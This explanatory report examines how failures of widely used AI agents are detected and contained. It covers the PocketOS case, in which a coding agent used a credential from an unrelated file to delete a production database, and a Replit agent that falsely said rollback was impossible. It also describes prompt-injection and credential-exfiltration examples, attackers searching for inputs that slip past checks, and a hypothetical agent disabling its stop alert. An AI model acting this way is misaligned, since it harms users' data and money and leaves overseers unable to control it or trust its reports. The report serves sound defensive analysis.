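# How failures of AI agents with very many users are detected, limited and traced to their causes

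## What an agent with many users is, and how its failures add up

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a mail account. An agent that misreads a request may pay the wrong bill or delete the wrong folder, while a chatbot would just give a bad answer. During 2026, several of the largest technology companies opened such agents to the general public. They have so many users that a failure a single user might meet once in several years happens to somebody every day.

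Companies try to contain these failures in four main ways. They can have the agent ask its user before it does anything consequential, set limits on its access that the model cannot override, have a second model check each action, or monitor all use and fix faults quickly. Most products combine the four, and people disagree about which to rely on most.

### The loop

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe agents as models that act on a user's behalf by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. In one of their examples a user wants an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The work goes roughly like this:

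1. Ordinary software around the model (engineers often call it the harness) assembles one long text out of the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool.
2. The model takes in that text and produces more text. Here the new text is a tool call, a single request to act or to read something outside the model: search the mailbox for the event's name.
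3. The software runs the search and adds the results to the end of the text.
4. The longer text goes back to the model, which produces the next call (open this message, write this file), and so on until it produces a final answer or the software ends the run.

The model requests an action on the mailbox and the software carries it out, so a check can be placed between the request and the action. The stored record of the run, including its messages, tool calls, results and times, is called the trace. Two traces of the same task can differ because the software picks the model's words partly at random, so a task that succeeded in testing may fail in use.

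The model keeps nothing between runs. The software saves notes or old conversations and pastes some of them into the next run's text, which looks like memory. OpenAI's dots, personal agents launched in September 2026, recall preferences from a user's past conversations with ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*. Wrong notes and notes planted by an attacker come back along with the right ones. One of the eleven real attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues collect was on ChatGPT's long-term memory.

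The loop can act on connected accounts. Each dot has its own virtual computer and can use more than 10,000 plugins, including Gmail, Slack and the grocery service Instacart. Google's *Put Gemini to work for you* presents it as an advantage that the company may already hold a user's emails, calendar, passwords, photos, files and payment cards, where its Gemini agent can reach them.

An agent can also start other agents. The software usually gives each sub-agent its own loop and a written task, and the first agent sees only what the sub-agent returns. This saves time on a job with several parts, but a user's instruction such as "don't email anyone yet" reaches the sub-agent only if the first agent's model copies it into the task.

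### Who is in the chain

The Google employee who wrote that post had Gemini phone the two nearest car dealerships and book a service for his minivan. Google is both the developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, which offers it in a product. A shop that builds a customer-service agent on someone else's model is only a deployer. The employee is the user, the person the agent acts for. The dealership staff who answered are outsiders. Gemini discloses at the start of a call that it is an AI, and businesses can opt out, but nobody at the dealerships chose the product or agreed to its terms.

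Other chains are longer. Claude Duet, an agent app that Anthropic unveiled in October 2026, connects to Gmail and Slack and pays through Stripe's or Shopify's digital wallets, as CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* describes. Each of those companies is a tool provider with its own records and rules. A business at the end of the chain may also refuse the agent. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Amazon banned Meta's agent Muse in October, citing privacy and security risks and complaining that Meta had given no advance notice. When something goes wrong, the shop has the order, the payment company has the charge and the deployer has the trace, so investigators may need all three records to work out what happened.

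### How many people

Most of the published numbers describe how many people could use an agent, not how many do. Google's agent, for example, was called Spark when it appeared in May 2026 for paying subscribers and is now called Tasks, according to UA.News' *Google opens free access to Tasks AI mode*. In November Google began offering it free to "hundreds of millions of people" in six countries, which is the number who could use it. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, claimed one billion users on an earnings call, according to Infobae's *Google prepara una experiencia de agentes unificados para los consumidores* (2026), but that figure covers the whole Gemini app, including chat.

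OpenAI's figures need the same care, because they don't count the people who have a working dot. iAfrica reports OpenAI's count of 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and more than 100 million paying subscribers. On 2 December, OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide, after an initial release on more expensive plans, as it announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. In *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*, Anthropic announced that it had merged its agent Cowork with ordinary Claude chat for Pro and Max subscribers. Duet began as a preview in the United States with a waiting list.

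Usage figures for Muse are firmer. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports that Mark Zuckerberg told investors more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had used it since its launch on 8 September, and that around a quarter of users engage with it daily. Taken at face value, that is about 2.5 million people a day. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from a few weeks after the launch, when over 3 million people gave the agent at least one prompt a week, out of over 4 million who used it in some way. Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* reports that over a quarter of users had shopped with Muse, with an average purchase above $200.

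### Where failures come from

In March 2026, Anthropic sorted the causes of dangerous actions by its coding agent, Claude Code, into four categories. These categories also apply reasonably well to agents that shop and answer mail.

An overeager action is a harmful step that an agent takes in an honest attempt to do its task, but that goes beyond what the user authorised. In gu-log's (2026) summary of Anthropic's scheme, the agent uses a credential it comes across, or deletes something that seemed to be in the way. The same can happen with a household task. Suppose a user wants a dentist's appointment on Friday, and the only free slot clashes with a meeting at the children's school. An overeager agent cancels the meeting.

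In an honest mistake, the agent is wrong about what its action will affect. Anthropic gives the case of an agent that treats a shared resource as if it existed only for testing. Similarly, a user might tell an agent to clear old photos off a phone, and the agent deletes them from an album that the whole family shares. The user had permitted it to delete private copies, but the agent was wrong about whose copies these were. In the dentist case, the agent had the facts right but lacked permission. The two failures need different repairs, because better information about what is shared would have saved the album but not helped with the meeting.

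Prompt injection is text planted in a page, mail or file that an agent reads and then obeys as if its user had written it. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. One message contains, in white letters on a white background, an instruction to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address, and the agent forwards it. This can work because the loop puts the user's request and the stranger's email into the same text. Removing everything that looks like an instruction would not solve the problem, because agents are supposed to pick up instructions as they work, for example from a tool's manual. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is summarising a logged software problem, discovers that the problem depends on another, and summarises both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

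The software developer Simon Willison distinguishes prompt injection from accidental damage and worries more about prompt injection. He describes it as someone smuggling malicious instructions to the agent inside other content. His greater worry makes sense because that person can try again with different wording, whereas nobody is trying to cause an accident.

The remaining cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that, as of March 2026, it did not see this in practice, though it evaluates every model for it. This is a developer's account of its own models. A hypothetical example is an agent that watches for cheap flights and, to keep running, switches off the alert its user would have used to stop it.

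These four cases can look the same from the outside. If a contract goes to the wrong person, the agent may have added a step that seemed helpful, confused two contacts with similar names, or followed an instruction in the contract itself. Anthropic argues that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. That seems right for prevention, but it leaves open what to fix afterwards. Anthropic tuned its own check to overeager actions and honest mistakes because those were the ones it had specific examples of from internal testing.

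OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, published in January 2025 for an early web-browsing agent, has an older list that includes users who deliberately request something harmful. Such requests are misuse of a working agent, which is a separate problem from an agent's failures.

Some failures have nothing to do with the model but still stop users from getting things done. On 2 November 2026, Instinct, a startup's agent that takes requests over WhatsApp, stopped replying to users. The company's chief executive said that a configuration error on Instinct's side had interrupted payments to one of its service providers, The Indian Express reports.

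### What scale changes

A thousand human assistants make a thousand assortments of mistakes. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, and a developer can change all of them with a single update. Google's free release of Tasks came with a new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. If a new model is slightly readier than the old one to skip a question to the user, then so is the agent of everyone who receives it. (A repair travels just as fast, which is the attraction of watching all use and fixing things quickly.)

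Planted text is also more effective when an agent has many users. Shopping is the biggest use of Muse, so many agents will read the same product pages. An attacker who gets a line of text into a popular page can reach many of them without picking victims.

The harm also reaches people who never signed up for the agent. In Google's examples, Gemini adds a spouse to calendar events and offers to text another parent about trading carpool duty. If it gets the day wrong, a child waits outside a gym, and the parent who was supposed to come never saw an approval prompt, which lets a user allow or refuse an action. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* describes rules that let a dot's owner decide what needs approval, but such settings protect the owner first.

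Google writes that it tested tasks extensively but has not eliminated all mistakes, as one would expect of any such product. The following example, in which every figure is invented, shows what a small remaining error rate adds up to.

One company's agents take 100 million actions a day, and a check examines each of them. One action in 10,000 is dangerous. The check has a miss rate, the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, of 20%. Its false-block rate, the share of harmless actions that it stops, is 0.5%. (The statistical names are false-negative and false-positive rate.) A day then looks like this:

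| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless actions | 499,950 | 99,490,050 | 99,990,000 |

The check misses 2,000 dangerous actions and stops about 500,000 harmless ones. Of its roughly 508,000 alarms, 8,000 are real, or about 1.6%. Most of the alarms are false, even though the check lets 99.5% of harmless actions through, because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by almost 10,000 to one. The 20% miss rate is not meant as a measurement either, though Willison points out that one real check, Claude Code's auto mode, would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases.

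A single user would see almost none of these failures. If the 100 million daily actions are spread over 2.5 million people, at 40 each, the check interrupts a given user needlessly about once in five days and misses a dangerous action about once in three and a half years. Most people would call that a reliable product, even though the company running it has about 2,000 dangerous actions get past the check each day.

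Lowering the miss rate barely changes the share of alarms that are real. Halving it to 10% would prevent 1,000 dangerous actions a day, which is well worth doing, but still only 1.8% of the alarms would be real. For half of them to be real at the original miss rate, the false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one harmless action in 12,500. Spending one minute reviewing each alarm would take more than a thousand people working eight-hour days. Claude Code avoids this workload because, after a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks its user, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains. A false block then causes only a short delay, so a much higher false-block rate is acceptable.

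The example also assumes that dangerous actions occur at random and that the check misses a random fifth of them. This may be a tolerable first approximation for overeager actions and honest mistakes, but it fails for prompt injection. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if such a check correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%, using search and optimisation techniques to find inputs that look benign and still get through. An input found this way may then work against every agent behind the same check. The check can miss that input nearly every time even if its average miss rate stays at 20%.

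## How a coding agent deleted the PocketOS database

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live records of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicles for car rental businesses. Nobody had attacked the company. The agent took a step its user had not asked for and misjudged what that step would destroy.

### Nine seconds

The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. The agent belonged to Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. As Crane tells it, events went like this:

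1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, roughly a key or password that did not fit. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway.
3. For that it needed an access token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for his services.
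4. It sent Railway a single command, volumeDelete, with the token and the volume's identifier. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately.

The volume held both the production data, meaning the live records that customers relied on, and Railway's backups of those records. Both were deleted. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

When he asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked. The agent wrote this after the event, so the explanation may reveal little about the cause. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive commands that the user hasn't requested. That rule names commands in git, the program that tracks changes to code, so strictly speaking it did not cover deleting a disk.

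### The loss and the recovery

Crane found the loss himself and within ten minutes wrote to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. His post mentions no warning from Cursor or Railway. The newest backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from businesses that no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. Some newer customers were missing from his database but were still being billed by the payment company Stripe.

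More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Yet both sides later said that the recovery took 30 minutes. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane's statement on Sunday that Cooper had stepped in "the moment he found out" and got the data back in that time. Cooper told Leib that it took half an hour from when his team connected with Crane. So the restoration was quick, but PocketOS waited about two days for it to begin. (Crane's statements don't fit together perfectly, because his Saturday post already quoted a reply from Cooper.)

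Accounts also differ on how much data Railway recovered. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that PocketOS was running again with all its data. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports the recovery of "a more recent backup", which could leave out whatever customers entered after Railway made it. In an announcement reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Crane said only that Railway had "recovered the data". Railway evidently restored the missing three months of data, but it is less clear whether it also restored data from the last few hours before the deletion.

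Crane believed that the backups had been deleted along with the volume. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to them and made them "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their services. He adds that Railway keeps separate off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, but he doesn't say which copy his colleagues used. Crane could reach neither kind that weekend and had to wait for Railway to step in.

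### What Railway changed

Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through its dashboard, but deletions requested through the API, the interface for software, took effect immediately. By the following Tuesday Railway had extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the change on 1 May. Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups. Abdelwahab promised to review how customers create tokens, since the existing process didn't make the right choice obvious.

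Railway already knew how the command behaved. On 13 April another customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had used it to delete the wrong production volume. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent because the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard, and did not mention disaster backups. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* also stated at the time that the command would permanently delete a volume and all its data. Railway seems to have left customers to be careful with the command until an agent's mistake drew millions of readers.

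The new delay was still in force in August, when an automated reply in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, told a customer that nobody could shorten it, even on request. The delay protects only against deletion, not against wiping. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help with a volume replaced by accident in May and was told that a deleted volume could be restored within 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" for a wiped one. Railway's *Backups* still lists as a caveat that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

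In mid-May, after the incident, Railway also introduced point-in-time recovery for Postgres databases. It continuously copies changes to separate storage, so customers can restore a database to any moment in roughly the last four weeks. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* still advises customers to export their own copies off-site, because only those would survive the deletion of a volume or a whole project.

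### The conditions for the loss

PocketOS lost its data that weekend because four conditions held at once. Changing any one of them would have prevented the loss or made it easy to reverse.

| Condition | Change | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent guessed what the deletion would affect | It checks the volume first, or asks Crane | No deletion |
| The agent could read a token with far wider powers than its purpose required | The token can change web addresses and nothing else | Railway refuses the command |
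| The command took effect with no confirmation and no delay | A person has to confirm, or the deletion waits 48 hours | No deletion, or Crane undoes it |
| The backups were on the same volume as the data | Crane has a recent copy elsewhere | He restores it and loses only the newest entries |

The agent's guess is the hardest of these to prevent. Crane stresses that he was using the most capable model on sale, with explicit safety rules. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5, made a similar mistake when it confused a production environment with a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. One report is not enough to tell whether newer models make such mistakes less often.

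Railway's tokens differ in how much they cover, so Crane is not quite right that every one has unlimited power. His was an account token, the broadest kind, which according to Railway's *Public API* covers all of a user's resources and workspaces. The narrowest kind covers one environment in one project. But a token for managing the web addresses of live services would presumably have had to cover production, so it might still have been able to delete the production volume. PocketOS needed a token limited by type of action. Other customers wanted something similar. In a forum thread that mariocodesforfun started about read-only access, another user asked for read-only tokens to use with AI agents.

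*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) gives some idea of how readily agents use credentials they come across. The researchers gave small models restricted database accounts and planted an administrator's credential in one of the tables. The agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request. That is well under 1%, but in most trials the agent never saw the credential. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them. The researchers made this count after looking at their first results, and the models are far smaller than Opus 4.6, so the exact rate is weak evidence about Cursor's agent.

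The researchers built one task to test whether hiding the credential would stop the agents from trying to get access. The agents never found the credential, but in 127 of 288 trials they guessed at administrator accounts instead, and the databases refused every attempt.

A confirmation step would have helped only if the agent could not complete it. Crane asks for such a step, but an agent could probably complete one of his examples, typing the volume's name. Approval by text message or email, which he also suggests, would be harder for an agent to get around, but it would interrupt the many automated scripts that delete things through the API with nobody present, whereas a delay would not.

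The 48-hour delay therefore looks like the best single change in this case. It would have worked whatever the agent believed and whatever the token allowed, as long as somebody noticed the loss within two days. Crane noticed it in less than ten minutes. PocketOS would still have gone offline, but probably for minutes or hours instead of a weekend. Restoring from a separate backup would have been slower and less complete, but such a backup would also have protected against a wiped volume.

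Kaya and colleagues find the same pattern in two earlier cases. In July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a production database during a declared freeze on changes, then told the user that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data. In February 2026 an agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a production database on Amazon's cloud service, along with its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff restored the database a day later from an internal snapshot. In all three cases, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data survived where the agent could not reach it.

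### Blame

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, but Railway more. He wrote that Cursor advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy production systems, and that its agents had ignored users' instructions before. In December 2025 a Cursor employee had acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit an agent to reading until the user approves a plan. Crane argued that Railway's design put every customer at risk through the missing confirmation, the broad tokens and the placement of backups. He was also angry that Railway had promoted a new connection for AI agents the day before the deletion. Abdelwahab replied that this connection uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and that the agent had bypassed it by calling the API directly.

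Critics blamed Crane. *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI* (Boran, 2026) quotes the most viral reply to Crane's post, which called it "both a scathing indictment of AI and also 100% this guy's fault", and finds the reply "not entirely wrong". In sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one user wrote that customers should be fine as long as they don't leave a production key in a random file. Cooper referred to a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token.

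Crane replied that his company had owned its mistake, which was "having a production key on our computer". But he compared Railway and Cursor to a carmaker that sells airbags it never installed. The driver may have caused the accident, he said, but had still paid for protection. This seems a fair answer about the token, because Railway itself admits that its process led users towards more access than they needed. It is weaker on backups, because Crane had no recent copy anywhere else and says that Railway's documentation stated where the backups were, though he calls the fact buried. Neither point settles who is legally responsible. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

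### Four views of the same command

People who want agents to ask before acting would say that Cursor should have shown Crane the deletion command and waited for his answer. Crane doesn't say in his post whether he had allowed the agent to run commands without asking.

People who prefer fixed limits think the mistake came earlier, when a token for managing web addresses was allowed to delete a disk. If the token's permissions had been narrower, the agent's guess would have produced an error message.

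Others would put a second model between the agent and Railway to allow or block actions in the user's place. This reviewer model could have stopped the call without knowing what was on the volume, because nobody had asked for a deletion and the token came from an unrelated file.

Those who rely on monitoring and quick repair would focus on the host, Railway. It could have noticed that a customer's production volume had suddenly disappeared and restored it before Crane wrote to anyone, or fixed the command after the customer's report eleven days earlier.

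## The case for asking the user before consequential actions

The argument for having agents ask first is that nobody knows better than the user what a request meant, even if the agent knows more about databases or air fares.

### What the user's agreement adds

When a dentist's appointment clashes with a meeting at the children's school, one parent would happily skip the meeting while another has waited months for it, and both may type the same request. A better model would guess right more often, particularly with notes on the user's habits, but the deciding fact may not be written anywhere the agent can read, and the agent can learn it by asking the user a one-line question.

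Supporters of approval can also argue that correctly guessing what a user would allow is not the same as having permission. Someone who takes a neighbour's car, rightly believing that the neighbour would have agreed, has still taken it without asking. On this argument, an action is authorised only if the user consents, and the agent cannot consent for the user. Consent also covers only what the person agreed to. A columnist applies this to spending in Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*: "A budget is a spending limit, not authorization to buy something." Under her suggested rule for email, approval of one message does not extend to later ones.

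A user who sees a step beforehand can also correct it cheaply. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* recounts how a tester's dot noticed that the tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared an invoice and sent it once the tester approved. If the fee was wrong, the tester could change a draft instead of apologising to a client. Approval helps afterwards too, because a record of what the user agreed to makes it easier to contest a purchase that turns out differently. (The same record can count against a user who approved the wrong thing.)

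This argument is most convincing for overeager actions, because the agent lacks permission for them. Asking helps with an honest mistake only if the user knows the fact that the agent got wrong. The owner of a shared photo album probably knows that it is shared, but may not notice which album the agent is about to clear. With planted text, a user may spot a strange address on an email containing a bank statement without seeing the white text that supplied the address. Users can consent only for themselves, so one parent's approval doesn't cover the other parent in a carpool.

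### The human-oversight duty in EU law

European lawmakers accepted part of this argument for the riskiest uses of AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, so its drafters evidently did not think that having a person oversee the system was enough.

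Article 14 does not require a prompt before every action. The deployer usually appoints the overseer, for example an employee in a recruitment department, and this need not be the person the agent acts for. A personal agent that rebooks flights would ordinarily not count as high-risk, but the same agent could if an employer used it to rank job applicants.

The duty does not apply yet because lawmakers postponed it through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

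### Forms of approval

Companies ask for the user's agreement at different moments, and the moment largely determines what the user is able to judge.

A prompt for each action comes last, just before the tool call. ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature for dots that OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, works this way. The user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the card, and approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet*). She can catch a wrong item or price, but she can't tell whether the agent overlooked a better offer. Nor can she be sure of getting her order, because a shop's fraud software may decline a legitimate purchase by an agent (Help Net Security, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, 2026). In the PocketOS case, a prompt might have contained little more than a command and a volume's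 identifier, which would not have told Crane what was on the disk. The user can trust a prompt more if ordinary software fills it in from the actual order than if the model writes it, since a model that has misunderstood the order will describe it wrongly.

With a standing allow-rule, the user approves a whole class of actions in advance, and the agent no longer asks about each one. Perez reports in *ChatGPT’s new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you* that OpenAI plans to let Wallet users preapprove purchases by spending limit, category and period. A rule allowing $100 a month for household goods looks sensible to the user who sets it, but she cannot foresee the purchases the agent will make under it, which might include $90 of ink for a printer she no longer owns.

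When the user approves a whole plan, she sees the aim and the intended steps before the agent starts, while they are still easy to change. Tom's Guide's *Stop prompting ChatGPT* describes a version for ongoing work, in which the user tells the dot to interview her, write its own job description (including which decisions it may make), and wait for her approval before starting. But a plan cannot cover what the agent will come across as it works. A plan for the PocketOS agent's task would have looked harmless, because the credential problem came up only later.

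The agent can also hand control of its browser to the user for the sensitive part of a task. OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent paused before steps such as sending emails or making purchases and prompted the user to take over, according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent Is Now LIVE for Plus, Pro, and Team Users*. The user then sees the actual page instead of a summary, and can type a password herself. However, she takes over partway through the task, and a checkout page doesn't show how the agent got there. The page may also belong to a convincing copy of the shop's site she had in mind.

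Finally, a user can watch a run and interrupt it. A reviewer who tried that same agent for BGR's *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide* (2025) could see every search and click live. He asked it to find a half-marathon and a marathon in Europe, no more than two weeks apart. After 23 minutes it delivered a detailed report, but it hadn't checked whether the races still had places. He pointed this out, and the agent fixed it in a minute. His correction shows the value of involving the user, but it came from reading the finished report. A live view shows what the agent is doing, so a user can easily miss a step it leaves out. Users also can't interrupt a single command that takes effect immediately, or a run that happens overnight while they are asleep.

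The Tom's Guide columnist also warns that pausing a dot may not stop its scheduled tasks or any work it has delegated to Codex or ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks. The user may have to stop each of these separately.

### The action rules of dots

In *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), OpenAI promises to "keep important decisions in your hands". Dots are meant to keep working between conversations, so they would be of little use if they asked about everything. The actions OpenAI allows depend on whether the user requested the work and how much damage a mistake could do.

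Before a user has asked for anything, an OpenAI dot can only do what the company calls proactive research, which means reading permitted connected sources and saving private notes. Its tools cannot directly send messages, change content through plugins or control a browser or computer. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* quotes these limits from OpenAI's help page and adds that neither the user's settings nor the dot itself can override them. This fixed limit on access removes the need to ask the user first.

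Built-in rules determine when the dot acts alone on work the user has assigned and when it asks first. Users can make these rules stricter or looser with Custom Rules, which are written instructions about particular actions. A separate check called Auto-review, which belongs to the reviewer-model approach, also examines certain actions before the dot takes them. Some actions then need the user's confirmation. The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI reports that users must complete others themselves, including changing passwords and moving money between financial accounts. This is probably because a mistake could lock the user out of an account or send money somewhere it is hard to recover from.

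Two features, shared plugin permissions and memory, fit poorly with the argument from consent. A dot can use connections that its owner set up earlier for ChatGPT or Codex. Somebody who connected a mailbox last year to search for old receipts may not have expected an agent to read it every night. Disconnecting an app stops new access but doesn't erase what the dot has already retained. At launch, users could not view or edit individual memories, and Tom's Guide wrote in December that they still could not delete them one by one. An owner who wants to contest a wrong note therefore has to correct the dot in conversation or reset it entirely.

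According to Diario TI, OpenAI admits that dots can make errors and that malicious instructions in pages, emails or documents remain a risk. It does not claim that user approval solves either problem.

With the expansion of 2 December 2026, OpenAI announced that a dot is now less likely to request "permission you've already given", but still checks before important actions. Dropping a question the user answered a minute ago does no harm and may lead her to read the next prompt more carefully. But the model now has to judge whether an earlier yes covers a new action, and the Tom's Guide rule about messages exists because an agent could judge this too generously.

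OpenAI also made signing in easier. With the user's approval, a dot can fill in a login from her 1Password vault or ChatGPT's password manager. Wallet, at first limited to some Pro subscribers in the United States, became available to Plus and Pro users there, who still approve every purchase. A dot can also make approved purchases with cards saved on shops' websites, apparently without Wallet's fingerprint check, so the Tom's Guide columnist recommends the same spending rule for every payment method.

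Payments are an example of where these changes are leading. In 2025, OpenAI's agent handed the browser back to the user when it was time to pay. Now the user touches a sensor, and under the planned spending rules she may not have to do anything. Each change is convenient, but it ties her agreement less closely to the particular purchase.

### Rebooking a flight

Suppose a user asks her dot to move Thursday's flight home to Friday. Some of the steps below are sorted according to OpenAI's rules, and the rest according to a judgement of how badly a mistake would affect her.

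| Step | Approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the booking, the fare rules and her calendar | None | She has given access, and reading changes nothing |
| Compare Friday's flights | None | She can still reject all of them |
| Log in to the airline's website | One approval | The agent can then act in her name |
| Change the booking and pay the difference | One approval | It spends her money and gives up her old seat |
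| Pay an airline that bans purchases by agents | Her own hand | Her consent doesn't bind the airline |
| Move money from savings to cover the fare | Her own hand | OpenAI reserves transfers for the user, and a wrong one may be hard to recover |
| Change a forgotten airline password | Her own hand | OpenAI reserves this too, since the password controls the account |
| Put the new times in her private calendar | None | Only she sees the entry, and she can easily undo it |
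| Tell the friend who is collecting her | One approval | Somebody else will rely on the message |

Delta and United both ban purchases by agents, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). On those airlines, the dot could at most prepare the choice and leave the purchase to her.

Before an agent changes a flight, its prompt should show the user the old and new flights side by side, with airports, luggage and the full cost, and whether they can change back. The Tom's Guide columnist gives the example of a cheaper flight whose fare leaves out luggage, or which departs from a different airport. A user who sees only "Friday, 14:10, $60 extra" could read the prompt carefully, approve it and still end up at the wrong airport.

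If the airline will not exchange the ticket, the dot has to buy a new one and cancel the old one. It should buy the new ticket first, check the airline's confirmation, and ask the user again before it cancels the old one. If it cancels first and the airline's fraud software then declines the card, she has no flight, even though she approved the payment.

In the simple case, the user answers three prompts, one each for the login, the flight change and the message. A frequent traveller might reasonably approve the login in advance, because it is the same each time. But the flight and fare differ on every trip, so approving changes in advance would mean agreeing to tickets she has never seen.

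## The case for limits the model cannot override

A user can tell her agent never to spend more than $200, or her bank can refuse any payment above $200 that the agent tries to make. The model will probably follow the instruction, which is part of the text it works from, but the bank's refusal doesn't depend on the model. People who favour fixed limits want ordinary software outside the model to limit the harm an agent can do, because a developer can then work out the worst possible outcome without predicting what the model will do.

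A program can open a file only by making a system call, which is a request to the operating system. If the operating system denies the request, the file stays closed. An instruction to the model not to open the file only makes the model less likely to try.

Christodorescu and colleagues compare training a model never to do something with a safety feature of processors, which can mark a region of memory so that nothing stored there ever runs as a program. The processor feature always works, so engineers can build on it. Training gives a weaker guarantee, which holds with some probability and depends on what the model reads. They doubt that anyone can build a provable defence on a model trained this way.

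*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, tells designers to consider the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the agent reads and sends mail, the attacker could read the mailbox and send messages from it. If the agent can save drafts but not send them, and has no other way to send data out, the attacker can do little more than leave unwanted drafts.

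The centre also recommends least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its current task needs. According to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, this means a model should have no more privileges than the people interacting with it. For example, a shop's customer-service agent should be able to open only the orders of the customer it is talking to.

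### What each limit bounds

In a sandbox, the operating system or the cloud host limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a strict sandbox. The first release of Cowork ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files, and could access little of the user's machine beyond the folder she had picked. A mistaken command to delete everything could erase that folder but not the rest of her files. Cowork can also open a folder in a mode that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them, although it could presumably still overwrite them.

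A network allowlist restricts where an agent can send data by listing the addresses it may contact. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included a step to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so the model had little basis for treating it as an attack. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network traffic work in such a case.

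If an agent logs in as its user, the service can't tell the two apart, and the user may have to change her password to shut the agent out. Giving the agent a separate account or token avoids this. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in her computer's password store and gives the agent's virtual machine a weaker token for each session, so revoking the token doesn't affect her access.

The safest credentials cover one resource and one kind of action, and expire soon. A thief who copied such a credential might be able to read one calendar until three o'clock. The token in the PocketOS case, however, covered everything its owner had at Railway.

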